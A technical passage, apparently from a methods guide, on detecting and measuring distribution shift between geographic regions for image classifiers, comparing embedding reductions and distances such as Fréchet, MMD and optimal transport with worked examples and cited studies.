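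Medical researchers face the same problem when one patient supplies several images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, worked partly with breast X-rays, where each exam has four images. They kept one exam per patient and always drew whole exams. The equivalent for wildlife pictures is to draw all the images from each selected camera. With up to 2,000 source images and 500 target images, they detected and correctly identified more than 80% of the shifts they simulated, which gives a rough idea of the sample size needed. Subtle shifts needed more images than obvious ones.

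### The classifier's own embeddings or a general encoder's

The embeddings can come from the classifier's last hidden layer, which feeds its linear head, or from a general encoder that was not trained on the task. Many general encoders are self-supervised, meaning they learned from unlabelled images, for example by matching two altered copies of the same picture.

Training shapes the classifier's own layer to separate its classes, so that layer responds strongly to differences that affect the predictions and weakly to others. Roschewitz and colleagues measured the consequences on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs by changing one property of the target sample at a time and counting how often a statistical test detected the change. When they changed the proportion of patients with the disease (label shift), tests on the classifier's output probabilities worked best. Tests on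 embeddings detected fewer than half of these shifts on average, even with 1,000 images.

The results for covariate shift were the opposite. Tests on the output probabilities detected under 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients. With a sample of 250 mammogram exams, they detected 25% of scanner changes, while tests on embeddings from any trained encoder detected at least 80%. The choice of encoder mattered most for subtle shifts. Self-supervised encoders detected 85% of the changes in patients' sex with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. The classifier's own layer and an encoder trained on the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, did worse, and in one dataset neither detected a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25%. A self-supervised encoder trained only on ImageNet photographs sometimes beat one trained on the relevant kind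 of medical image.

A more sensitive encoder is not always better. A different mix of male and female patients may have no effect on accuracy, and a general encoder will also respond to soil colour or film grain that the classifier handles without trouble. Lee and Kim found that one direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24% of the distance between real photographs and computer-generated ones, and that it mostly reflected how simple the composition was. A team comparing photographs from two countries could likewise end up measuring how people frame their pictures.

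No general encoder is best for every kind of image. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024) grouped embeddings of unfamiliar datasets and scored how well the groups matched the true classes, with 100 for a perfect match. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images of land cover, three self-supervised encoders scored between 74 and 78, while an encoder of the same design trained on ImageNet labels scored 67. On species photographs from iNaturalist, the self-supervised encoders scored 13 to 16 and the supervised encoder scored 25.

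There is less direct evidence from geography. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between countries using embeddings from a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet labels. The rank correlation between this distance and the loss relative to a local model was 0.71 for the Flickr photographs of Geo-YFCC, 0.46 for the satellite images of FMoW-WILDS and 0.34 for the object photographs of GeoDE. On the satellite images, an encoder that used only coordinates did better. The study excluded countries with few images, leaving 25 in FMoW-WILDS and 19 in GeoDE, so the results may not carry over to the places where data are scarcest.

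For satellite images, comparing the average value of each spectral band between regions is an extra check that takes little compute and no neural network. *Transfer Learning with Pretrained Remote Sensing Transformers* (2022) compared biomes this way across 15 bands, and also by 768-dimensional embeddings from a satellite encoder. A large gap in the band averages is easy to trace to a cause, such as drier vegetation or a different sensor.

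If time allows, both the classifier's outputs and the embeddings of a self-supervised encoder are worth computing. Roschewitz and colleagues combined the two and detected over 80% of shifts of nearly every kind with 1,000 images.

### Why 768 dimensions are too many for 500 images

Suppose that two samples of $n$ images come from the same distribution, so that there is no shift at all, and that each of the $d$ embedding coordinates has variance 1. The average of one coordinate over a sample has variance $1/n$, and the difference between the two averages has variance $2/n$. The squared distance between the two mean embeddings adds up $d$ such differences, so its expected value is

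$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar z_1 - \bar z_2 \rVert^2 = \frac{2d}{n}$$

Even when the image distribution has not changed, the expected squared distance between two samples of 500 images is 3.07 with all 768 dimensions and 0.2 with 50 fixed directions.

Now suppose the target mean shifts by 0.45 standard deviations along one direction, which adds 0.2 to the squared distance. If the coordinates are independent, the expected squared distance in 768 dimensions rises from 3.07 to 3.27, but the typical chance variation is about 0.16, so the shift is easy to miss. In 50 dimensions that include the right direction, the expected squared distance doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, and the chance variation is only 0.04. The 50 directions have to be fixed beforehand, because picking the directions in which these two samples differ most will produce a large distance whether or not there is a shift.

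A small sample affects estimates of covariances more than estimates of means. A covariance matrix records how each pair of coordinates varies together, and some distances between regions, such as the Fréchet distance, need one for each region. For 768 coordinates, the matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. After the sample mean is subtracted, the 500 embeddings add up to zero, so at most 499 of them are linearly independent and the matrix has rank at most 499. The estimated variance is therefore exactly zero in at least 269 directions, purely because the sample is small.

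Lee and Kim had this problem with proteins, where 467 samples in 1,536 dimensions gave a covariance matrix of rank 466 at most. They also report that the standard code for one such distance crashes on 32 samples in 32 dimensions but runs on 40. Computing the matrix square root differently prevents the crash, but it does not make a covariance estimated from 40 samples accurate.

### Principal component analysis

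Principal component analysis, or PCA, replaces the coordinates with a smaller number of directions in which the embeddings vary most. It takes four steps:

1. Average the embeddings of the fitting images to get $\mu$, and subtract it from each embedding.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of the result.
3. Find its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions, and sort them by the variance along each.
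4. Put the first $k$ into a matrix $V$ and replace every embedding $z$, from either region, with the $k$ numbers $V^\top (z - \mu)$.

Both regions need the same $\mu$. If the analyst centres each region on its own average, any difference between the averages disappears.

The directions can be fitted to source images only, or to source and target images pooled. Fitting to source images only keeps the directions the same for every target region, so the distances to different regions are comparable. But a feature that barely varies in the source region, such as snow in a tropical training set, may get no component. Pooling reduces that risk. If two equal samples differ by $\delta$ in their averages along some direction, pooling them adds $\delta^2/4$ to the variance there. For example, a gap of 1 raises a variance of 0.01 to 0.26, which may be enough for the direction to be kept. However, a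 separate pooled fit for each target region produces different directions each time, so the distances are no longer comparable. For ranking many regions, one fit on a pool of the source and all the candidate regions, with equal numbers from each, avoids both problems.

If the components are fitted only to source images, the analyst can easily check how much they miss by computing the share of the target images' squared distance from $\mu$ that lies outside the $k$ directions. If this share is much larger than it is for held-out source images, the target images vary in ways the components do not cover.

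Studies often keep 32 components, more from habit than proof. The practical upper limit depends on the number of target images. With 500 images, there are about 16 images per component at 32 components and about 8 at 64. Repeating the comparison with half and twice as many components will show whether the ranking of the regions depends on this choice.

PCA reduces the chance distance between means by less than the example with 50 directions suggests. When variances are unequal, the total variance replaces $d$ in the formula, and PCA keeps the directions with the most variance. If 50 components hold 80% of the variance, the expected chance distance falls by only a fifth. Rescaling each component to unit variance on source data gives the fall from 3.07 to 0.2, but it also gives minor components the same weight as major ones. The gain for covariances does not depend on rescaling, because a 50-dimensional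 covariance matrix has 1,275 distinct entries, which 500 images can estimate reasonably well.

### Random projections and autoencoders

A random projection multiplies the embedding by a matrix of random numbers. In the sparse version, most entries are zero. For a reduction from $D$ to $K$ dimensions, an entry is $+\sqrt{v/K}$ or $-\sqrt{v/K}$ with probability $1/(2v)$ each, and 0 otherwise, where $v = \sqrt{D}$. For 768 dimensions, about one entry in 28 is nonzero. The matrix doesn't depend on the data, so no information about the target can leak into the choice of directions. The projection preserves squared distances on average.

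The weakness of random projection is that it keeps noise in the same proportion as a real shift. Fifty random perpendicular directions contain on average 50/768 of any shift, so the shift of 0.2 in the example shrinks to 0.013, well below the chance variation of 0.04. Random projection makes covariances manageable and computation fast, but it does not help a small shift stand out.

An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together, one to compress an image or embedding to a few numbers and the other to rebuild the original from them as closely as possible. Unlike PCA, it can capture curved structure, but it needs far more images and has many more settings to tune. Few projects that start from a good pretrained encoder will need one.

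### What *Failing Loudly* compared

The classifier's own probabilities are a reduction too, from 2,048 numbers to 62 in the case of a land-use classifier. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared this option with the others in what became the standard reference on the subject. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects, and simulated shifts such as rotation, noise and the removal of part of a class. PCA, random projection and the autoencoders all reduced the pictures to 32 numbers, after fitting on the training data where fitting was needed. One kind of test examined each number separately, with a correction for making many tests, and another examined all of them jointly. The table shows how often the tests detected the shifts:

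| Reduction | Separate tests, 200 images | Separate tests, 1,000 images | Joint test, 200 images | Joint test, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw pixels) | 41% | 54% | 32% | 55% |
| PCA | 41% | 54% | 40% | 55% |
| Random projection | 34% | 55% | 31% | 54% |
| Autoencoder, untrained | 41% | 56% | 45% | 61% |
| Autoencoder, trained | 43% | 55% | 45% | 59% |
| Classifier's probabilities | 51% | 70% | 35% | 50% |

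Testing each of the classifier's probabilities separately worked best overall. An autoencoder with random weights did about as well as a trained one, and PCA was hardly better than raw pixels except in the joint test on small samples.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. The other methods started from the raw pixels of tiny images, while a forecaster today starts from the embeddings of a strong encoder. *Failing Loudly* also measured whether a test could detect a shift, but a forecaster who takes a classifier to another continent already knows that there is one. The forecaster needs to know how large the shift is and how much it harms accuracy. In one of the experiments, the source images showed objects from one side and the target images showed them from the other. The tests correctly detected this difference, but it did not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

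*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) later ranked the methods differently, using 130,486 photographs of the retina. A domain classifier did best overall. *Failing Loudly* had found this method poor with 100 images or fewer and better with more. After training on 500 images, the domain classifier perfectly detected shifts in image quality and in patients' other illnesses. The task classifier's outputs did equally well for other illnesses but could not detect a change in patients' sex. The domain classifier detected that change 79% of the time, but it needed 30,000 training images.

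Shrinking the images also reduces the data, which is easy to overlook. When Koch and colleagues shrank images from 512 to 96 pixels a side, the domain classifier's detection rate for a change in image quality fell from 81% to 45% with 100 test images.

### Why t-SNE and UMAP pictures are not measurements

A plot of the first two principal components projects the embeddings onto a plane, so distances between points can be shorter than in the full embedding space but never longer. *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* (2021) used such a plot to study the errors of an aircraft classifier trained in Southern California and run in Northern California. Two popular alternatives, t-SNE and UMAP, show the images in much neater clusters. They are designed to keep neighbours together and do not reliably preserve the distances between clusters.

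Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show how badly this can mislead. For every point $i$, t-SNE computes how likely each other point $j$ is to be its neighbour, from the squared distances $D_{ij}$ and a width $\sigma_i$:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-D_{ij}/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-D_{ik}/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator of t-SNE's similarities by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose squared distances are 1 within a group and 100 between groups, so that points in different groups are ten times farther apart than points in the same group. After adding 10,000 to every squared distance, they are only 0.5% farther apart, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same picture.

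Bergam and colleagues also prove that, for any two pictures t-SNE can produce, there are two datasets with nearly identical distances between points that produce them. In one experiment, adding a single point at the centre of the data destroyed two clear clusters. They further prove that a t-SNE picture cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others, so a very unusual image from the new region can end up inside a cluster of familiar ones.

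*On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) cautions against taking UMAP plots at face value. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that published analyses commonly interpret distances between clusters in plots that do not preserve those distances. The plots are still useful for choosing which images to inspect, but any distance between regions should be computed from the embeddings or a linear reduction of them.

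### What a reduction can throw away

Only a few directions of the last hidden layer affect the predictions. For example, suppose a classifier has three-number embeddings and the scores $s_{\text{crop}} = z_1$ and $s_{\text{other}} = z_2$. The softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, $z_1 - z_2$, so only one of the three directions affects the predictions. The embeddings (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 9) are far apart, yet both give "crop" a probability of 0.73. With $K$ classes there are $K-1$ independent differences between scores, so at most $K-1$ directions affect the predictions. For a 62-class land-use classifier on ResNet50 embeddings, that is at most 61 of the 2,048 directions.

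The linear head's weights are enough to find the directions it uses. The analyst subtracts the average of the $K$ weight lists from each list, applies a singular value decomposition to the resulting matrix, and keeps the directions with non-zero singular values. Projecting an embedding onto these directions gives the used part, and subtracting that from the embedding gives the unused part.

PCA chooses components by variance and ignores the classifier's weights, so the components need not match the directions the classifier uses. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) tested this in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using a ResNet50 trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes. They found that one unused direction, which raises every class score by the same amount and so has no effect on the probabilities, aligned with many of the high-variance components, most strongly with the first.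 PCA can therefore keep a direction that is irrelevant to the predictions and drop one that separates two similar antelopes.

Discarding the part of the embedding that the classifier doesn't use can hide a drop in accuracy. Consider the satellite images that a classifier calls "crop" with a probability of 90%. In the source region, 90% of them are fields and the rest are golf courses, which the embedding distinguishes from fields only along an unused direction, perhaps one that reflects their sand bunkers. In the target region, half of them are golf courses. Accuracy on these images has fallen from 90% to 50%, but the classifier's probabilities and all the used directions look the same as before. For an analyst who kept only the used part, this is concept shift, because the same embedding values now come with different labels. The full embedding shows that the mix of images has changed.

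Changes in the unused directions can therefore be a sign of a concept shift, but they never prove one, because an unfamiliar variety of wheat might cause equally large changes without reducing the classifier's accuracy.

Experiments on unfamiliar images support keeping both parts of the embedding. *ViM* (2022) points out that class scores lose some of the embedding's information that helps to recognise such images. Zöngür and colleagues measured the difference, though they also counted directions with a slight effect on the class scores as unused. On images very unlike the training set, similarity to the training images in the unused part gave an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.88 for the whole embedding and 0.76 for the used part. On images closer to the training set, all three scored around 0.7. Most target regions are probably more like the second case, so the unused part should help a forecaster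 only modestly.

It makes sense to measure shift separately in the parts of the embedding that the classifier does and doesn't use, with PCA on the unused part because it is so large. A shift in the used part is a more direct reason to expect different predictions. If only the unused part has shifted, it is worth looking at the images before trusting a forecast based on the classifier's probabilities.

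### The no-shift baseline

To interpret a distance of 3.07, the analyst needs to know what distances the same procedure gives when there is no shift. For this baseline, the analyst draws two random, non-overlapping samples from the held-out source images and runs the whole procedure on them, including the reduction. Each sample must be the same size as the target sample, because the distance produced by chance depends on sample size. Repeating this a few hundred times gives the range of distances that chance alone produces. If the target's distance falls inside that range, the measurement provides no evidence of a shift.

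Random samples from the source share the same sites, so comparing them leaves out ordinary differences between sites. With 50 unit-variance dimensions and the camera example above, two random halves of 1,000 pictures from the same five cameras have an expected squared distance of about 0.2. Two samples of 500 pictures from different sets of five cameras in the same region have an expected squared distance of 2 × 50 × 0.0614 = 6.1. A target sample at a squared distance of 5 would therefore look alarming compared with 0.2, even though different cameras in the same region would be expected to differ by more than that. With 100 cameras in each sample, the expected squared distance between different sets of cameras drops to 0.44.

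The second baseline therefore compares groups of source sites with each other, each group having as many sites as the target sample. It shows how far apart the embeddings of different places can be within the region where the classifier's accuracy is already known. For distances in the classifier's last layer, these should be sites it did not train on, since training can make the embeddings of familiar sites more alike. If the source has only a few sites, the baseline will be rough, and it is better to report each distance than to compute a percentile.

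Baseline comparisons sometimes give unexpected results. The tests in *Failing Loudly* flagged a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, mostly because the training examples of the digit 6 leaned slightly to the right. Roschewitz and colleagues drew test samples without any shift and got false alarms at about the intended rate of 5%, except on the mammograms. There, tests on the classifier's outputs gave somewhat too many false alarms because one class was rare and small samples differed by chance.

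Hospitals use control charts to monitor a classifier over time. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes these as plots of a statistic with limits that mark its normal range, and staff investigate only when the statistic crosses a limit. For a new region, the distances between sites within the source can set the limit on the region's own distance from the source.

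## Measuring the distance between two regions

A distance between two sets of embeddings helps forecast accuracy only if larger distances tend to come with more errors. Learning theory gives a reason to expect this, but the argument includes one quantity that cannot be estimated from unlabelled images.

### Why distance should bear on error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a classifier's error in the target region. Take a family of classifiers, such as all the linear heads that fit one encoder, and let $h$ be the one in use. Then

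$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + D + \lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the shares of source and target images that $h$ labels wrongly. The divergence $D$ measures how much the mix of images differs, as far as this family of classifiers can tell. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of the images in each region, and $D$ is the largest gap between those shares that any two of them produce:

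$$D = \max_{h_1, h_2} \big|\, P_S[h_1 \neq h_2] - P_T[h_1 \neq h_2] \,\big|$$

The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest total error, source plus target, that a single classifier from the family can achieve.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. When $h$ mislabels a target image, either $h^*$ mislabels it too or the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + P_T[h \neq h^*]$. Moving from the target to the source changes the share of disagreements by at most $D$. When the two classifiers disagree on a source image, at least one of them is wrong, so $P_S[h \neq h^*] \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

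In the earlier crop example, type A images make up 60% of the source and 36% of the target, so $D$ is 0.24. The classifier's source error is 0.20, and it is the best single classifier for both regions. Its source and target errors add up to 0.37 under covariate shift and 0.48 under label shift. The bound on target error is therefore 0.81 under covariate shift and 0.92 under label shift, while the true errors are 0.17 and 0.28. Under label shift, the bound guarantees only that accuracy is at least 8%, which is no use as a forecast.

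In the example, $D$ is 0.24 under both assumptions because it depends only on the images, while $\lambda$ changes with the labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes $\lambda$ as a term that nobody can estimate in advance. Using a distance as a warning sign therefore means assuming that some classifier would do well in both regions. Even then, a large $D$ allows a large loss of accuracy but does not imply one.

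Training an encoder to make the two regions look alike, as Cai and colleagues did with satellite images, can shrink $D$ but raise $\lambda$. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a finding that the best joint error is much higher on such embeddings than on those of an ordinary pretrained ResNet50.

Anyone copying the bound from a paper should check how the paper defines the divergence, because definitions differ by a factor of two. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) writes the middle term as half of a divergence, which has to be twice $D$ for the bound to hold. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) defines the divergence as $D$ itself. Combining the first paper's half with the second's definition gives a bound that can be false. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* also notes that $D$ is hard to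 estimate, because it requires a search over all pairs of classifiers. The distances below are practical substitutes. They are all computed from embeddings, usually reduced ones, and all need a no-shift baseline. The source embeddings are $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and the target embeddings are $v_1, \dots, v_m$.

### Average cosine distance

The cosine distance between two embeddings is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. Zhang, Klemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Performance under Geographic Distribution Shifts*, computed it for every pair of one source and one target image and took the average:

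$$d_{\cos} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j}\left(1 - \frac{u_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert \lVert v_j\rVert}\right)$$

Computing the mean cosine distance between images from the two regions doesn't require comparing every pair. The distance equals $1 - \bar u \cdot \bar v$, where $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are the regions' average embeddings after each embedding is scaled to length 1. This takes one pass through the data, so it requires the least computation of the distances.

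The shortcut shows that the distance depends only on the two average embeddings, which is a weakness. Worse, a region can be farther from itself than from another region. Suppose half the source embeddings point east and half point north. Half of all source pairs are then perpendicular, so the source is at distance 0.5 from itself, but it is only 0.29 from a target region whose embeddings all point north-east. Subtracting half of each region's distance to itself fixes this second problem and leaves $\tfrac12\lVert \bar u - \bar v\rVert^2$, which is 0.04 in this example and zero for identical regions. Zhang, Klemmer and colleagues concede that an average of pairwise distances cannot describe how those distances are spread.

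### Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance summarises each region by the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of its embeddings:

$$d_F^2 = \lVert \mu_S - \mu_T \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_S + \Sigma_T - 2(\Sigma_S \Sigma_T)^{1/2}\right)$$

$\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power ½ is a matrix square root. With a single coordinate, the second part is the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the means are 0 and 2 and the standard deviations are 1 and 3, the squared distance is 4 + 4 = 8. The matrix square root is the slow step because its running time grows with the cube of the number of dimensions, but it takes little time for 50 components. A developer can publish the source mean and covariance once, and users can then compute the distance without any source images.

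Small samples are a bigger problem than computing time. With no shift and $d$ independent coordinates of variance 1, errors in the estimated covariances add a second term to the expected chance distance between the means:

$$\frac{2d}{n} + \frac{d(d+1)}{2n}$$

With 500 images and 50 components, the covariances add 2.55 to the 0.2 from the means. They also raise the typical chance variation from 0.04 to about 0.11, so a real shift that adds 0.2 is much harder to detect.

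Unequal sample sizes can also cause regions to be ranked incorrectly. With a very large source sample, a target region identical to the source would appear to be about 3.4 away if measured with 200 images and 0.34 away with 2,000. The regions with the fewest images would appear farthest from the source, so the analyst should draw the same number from each.

The Fréchet distance also misses any difference that leaves the mean and covariance unchanged. Suppose half the source images, perhaps of dense forest, lie at −1 along some direction in feature space, and the other half, perhaps of open grassland, lie at +1. If the target images instead form a single bell-shaped cluster with mean 0 and variance 1 along that direction, and the regions otherwise match, the distance between them is zero.

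### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares how similar images are within each region with how similar they are across the two. It needs a similarity function, usually

$$k(u, v) = e^{-\lVert u - v\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

This is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The analyst computes all the similarities and combines three averages:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(u,u') + \mathbb{E}\,k(v,v') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(u,v)$$

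The two within-region averages leave out the pairing of each image with itself. The expected value of the MMD estimate is therefore zero when there is no shift, whatever the sample sizes, and a single estimate can be slightly negative. Having few target images makes the MMD noisier but not systematically larger, which is its main advantage over the Fréchet distance. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser et al.) used MMD for its joint tests.

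The result depends on the width $\sigma$. If it is far too small, every image counts as unlike every other and the MMD is near zero for any pair of regions. If it is far too large, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means divided by $\sigma^2$. A common choice is the median distance between images in the pooled sample. The analyst should use the same $\sigma$ when comparing several target regions, because a separate median for each region changes the scale. The amount of computation grows with the square of the sample size but is manageable for a few thousand images.

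### Optimal transport

Optimal transport treats the source images as piles of earth and the target images as holes, and finds the cheapest way to move one onto the other. A plan $\pi$ specifies how much of source image $i$ goes to target image $j$:

$$\mathrm{OT} = \min_{\pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\, c(u_i, v_j), \qquad \sum_j \pi_{ij} = \frac1n, \quad \sum_i \pi_{ij} = \frac1m$$

The cost $c$ can be the cosine distance or the squared distance between embeddings. Suppose two source images lie at 0 and 10 on a line and two target images at 1 and 12, and the cost is the distance moved. The best plan moves 0 to 1 and 10 to 12, at an average cost of 1.5. The average over all four pairs is 6, mostly because it includes 0 to 12 and 10 to 1, which the best plan doesn't use.

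Exact solutions become slow with thousands of images. The Sinkhorn method adds a penalty, $\varepsilon \sum \pi_{ij} \log \pi_{ij}$, that favours spread-out plans and allows a quick solution:

1. Compute the cost table and set $K_{ij} = e^{-c(u_i, v_j)/\varepsilon}$.
2. Start with $b_j = 1$ for every target image.
3. Set $a_i = \frac{1/n}{\sum_j K_{ij} b_j}$, then $b_j = \frac{1/m}{\sum_i K_{ij} a_i}$, and repeat until the values settle.
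4. The plan is $\pi_{ij} = a_i K_{ij} b_j$.

The penalty blurs the plan, so a region no longer has zero distance from itself. Take a region with two images, where moving between them costs 1 and staying put costs nothing. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the plan moves 12% of the earth from one image to the other for no reason, at a cost of 0.12. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this by subtracting the self-distances:

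$$S_\varepsilon(S,T) = \mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(S,T) - \tfrac12 \mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(S,S) - \tfrac12 \mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(T,T)$$

Zhang, Klemmer and colleagues used the penalised version without describing a correction. In the 2026 study of distances between countries, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the self-distances and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.01. For numerical stability, they also divided the costs for each pair of countries by the largest cost in that pair. This puts each pair on its own scale, which can change the order of the distances. Suppose that moving country X onto the source costs 0.20 and the largest single cost is 0.8, while for country Y the figures are 0.12 and 0.4. After division, X is at 0.25 and Y at 0.30, so Y now appears farther from the source than X. One odd photograph can be enough to cause this, and dividing every pair by the same constant avoids it.

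Optimal transport also has a chance distance, which falls slowly as samples grow. In the worst case it falls in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$, so with 50 independent dimensions, going from 500 to 5,000 images would cut it by less than 5%. It usually falls faster for real embeddings, because they vary mainly in fewer directions. Subtracting self-distances does not remove this error when $\varepsilon$ is small, because the plan between a sample and itself matches every image to its own copy, which makes the self-distance almost zero. Measuring the error requires a baseline computed between two separate source samples.

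The plan also shows which source images each target image resembles. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the United States and Brazil, where the plan links similar-looking images from the two countries. Target images that the plan matches to dissimilar source images are good candidates for a closer look.

### A domain classifier

Training a classifier to tell the two regions apart, as for importance weighting, also yields a distance. Wang, Khodadadzadeh and Zurita-Milla (2024), in *On the use of adversarial validation for quantifying dissimilarity*, set out a procedure for maps:

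1. Draw as many prediction locations at random as there are training samples.
2. Label the prediction locations 0 and the training samples 1, and remove the quantity that the map is meant to predict.
3. Shuffle the data and split them into two halves.
4. Train a classifier on one half. They used a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, with 500 trees.
5. Compute the AUC on the other half.
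6. Convert it to a percentage, counting anything below 0.5 as zero:

$$\text{dissimilarity} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC} - 0.5}{0.5} \times 100\%$$

They recommend using the same type of model for this classifier as for the map, so that the dissimilarity reflects differences the map's model could pick up.

If a domain classifier has error rate $e$ on equal-sized samples from the two regions, the share of images it assigns to the target differs between the regions by $1 - 2e$. The $D$ in the bound is the largest such difference for a domain classifier that can use only whether two classifiers from the family disagree on an image. In the crop example, the best rule assigns type B images to the target. Its error is (0.40 + 0.36)/2 = 0.38, so the difference is 1 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.24, which is the value of $D$.

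Wang and colleagues compared ways of estimating a model's error from its training data on real and synthetic datasets. Random cross-validation, which holds out random groups of samples in turn, was most accurate when dissimilarity was low, usually below 30%. Methods that hold out whole areas or clusters did better as dissimilarity rose, but no method was accurate at 90% or more. Their models predicted numbers from tables of variables, so these thresholds may not carry over to image classifiers.

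Dissimilarity cannot exceed 100%. If two regions differ by a shift of 2 standard deviations along one direction, the best possible AUC is 0.92 and the dissimilarity is 84%. The dissimilarity rises to 99.5% for a shift of 4 and about 100% for a shift of 6. With strong embeddings, the classifier may separate almost any two countries perfectly, perhaps by film grain or sensor, and the score then cannot be used to tell which country is farther away.

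The random split in step 3 also lets the classifier score well by recognising individual cameras, so all images from a site belong in the same half. Even with no shift, the dissimilarity can easily reach 10% by chance with 500 independent images from each region, and it can reach 23% with 100.

### The area of applicability

A regional distance gives no clue as to which images are the problem. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space*, instead scored every location on a map by its distance from the training data. Their dissimilarity index takes four steps:

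1. Standardise each input variable with the mean and standard deviation of the training data.
2. Multiply it by its importance in the trained model.
3. Find the distance $d_k$ from the new point $k$ to the nearest training point.
4. Divide by $\bar d$, the average distance between all pairs of training points: $\mathrm{DI}_k = d_k / \bar d$.

In their illustration, a new point lies 114.05 from its nearest neighbour and the average distance is 124.1, so the index is 0.92.

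The threshold is set by computing the same index for each training point, using the nearest training point from a different cross-validation fold (a group of samples held out together). It is the largest of these values after discarding outliers, meaning values above the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. New points with an index at or below the threshold form the area of applicability, where the cross-validated error should hold on average. For an image classifier, the inputs can be embeddings, and the share of target images outside the area roughly summarises how different the region is from the training data.

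Meyer and Pebesma tested this on 972 simulated maps of Europe, where they knew the true values. Errors inside the area matched the cross-validated error on average, and errors outside were much larger. In one map, the typical error was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside. The index correlated with the true error at 0.71, or 0.62 without the importance weights. Predicting the error at each location from the index worked less well. Across all 972 maps, the predictions explained only 21% of the variation in true error on average, even though the simulated quantity depended entirely on the inputs.

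Meyer and Pebesma's 2020 preprint lists several doubts about the method, including that one isolated training point can make a place count as covered and that the importance weights lack a formal justification. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), which documents their software, addresses the problem of isolated points with a second measure, the number of training points within the threshold distance.

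The area of applicability also depends on the form of cross-validation. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, simulated maps of forest biomass in the Amazon basin. Methods that hold out blocks gave a lower accuracy estimate than random cross-validation, but the estimate applied to a larger area. An area of applicability is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the cross-validation method. When the model predicted for an entirely separate area, every form of cross-validation overestimated its accuracy, though the estimates were closer to the true accuracy inside the area of applicability.

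In *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage*, Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues (2026) trained a model on forests in Romania's Făgăraș Mountains, using terrain, distance to roads and TESSERA satellite embeddings. The model's area of applicability covered 98.4% of the local forest but only 65.0% of forest across the whole Carpathian range. Coverage was at least 78% at elevations between 700 and 2,000 metres but 18.3% below 400 metres, which suggests that new labels would help most at low elevations.

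All the labels came from the Făgăraș, so those percentages do not show that the model works in the covered 65%. Ratsakatika and colleagues also found that the model's score fell from 0.84 to 0.73 when they removed training labels within 10 km of the test areas, on a scale where guessing scores 0.21 and a perfect model scores 1. The lower score is the safer starting point for estimating performance in distant forests.

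Evidence for deep networks is recent and mixed. Görgen, Heilig and colleagues (2026), in *Area of Applicability for Deep Learning*, applied the idea to network embeddings of 480,038 satellite images from ten European countries. For land-cover classification, images inside the area had about 9% more error than the reference, slightly worse than expected. Images outside had about 31% more error when the method used straight-line distance and 58% more when it used cosine distance. For estimating the share of each land cover, however, cosine distance separated good from bad predictions less well. Using 200 neighbours instead of one also weakened the separation for classification.

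### A nearer region that does more harm

Suppose that embeddings have two coordinates and that two equally common classes are centred at (0, 1) and (0, −1), with variance 1 in each coordinate. The classifier chooses the upper class when the second coordinate is positive. An image from either class falls on the correct side with a probability of 84.1%, so accuracy is 84.1%.

In Region A, every image moves by (2, 0), which leaves the second coordinate and the accuracy unchanged. In Region B, every image moves by (0, 1), which puts the class centres at (0, 2) and (0, 0). The classifier there gets 97.7% of the upper class right but only 50% of the lower class, for an accuracy of 73.9%.

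| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine distance | 1 | 1 |
| Squared Fréchet distance | 4 | 1 |
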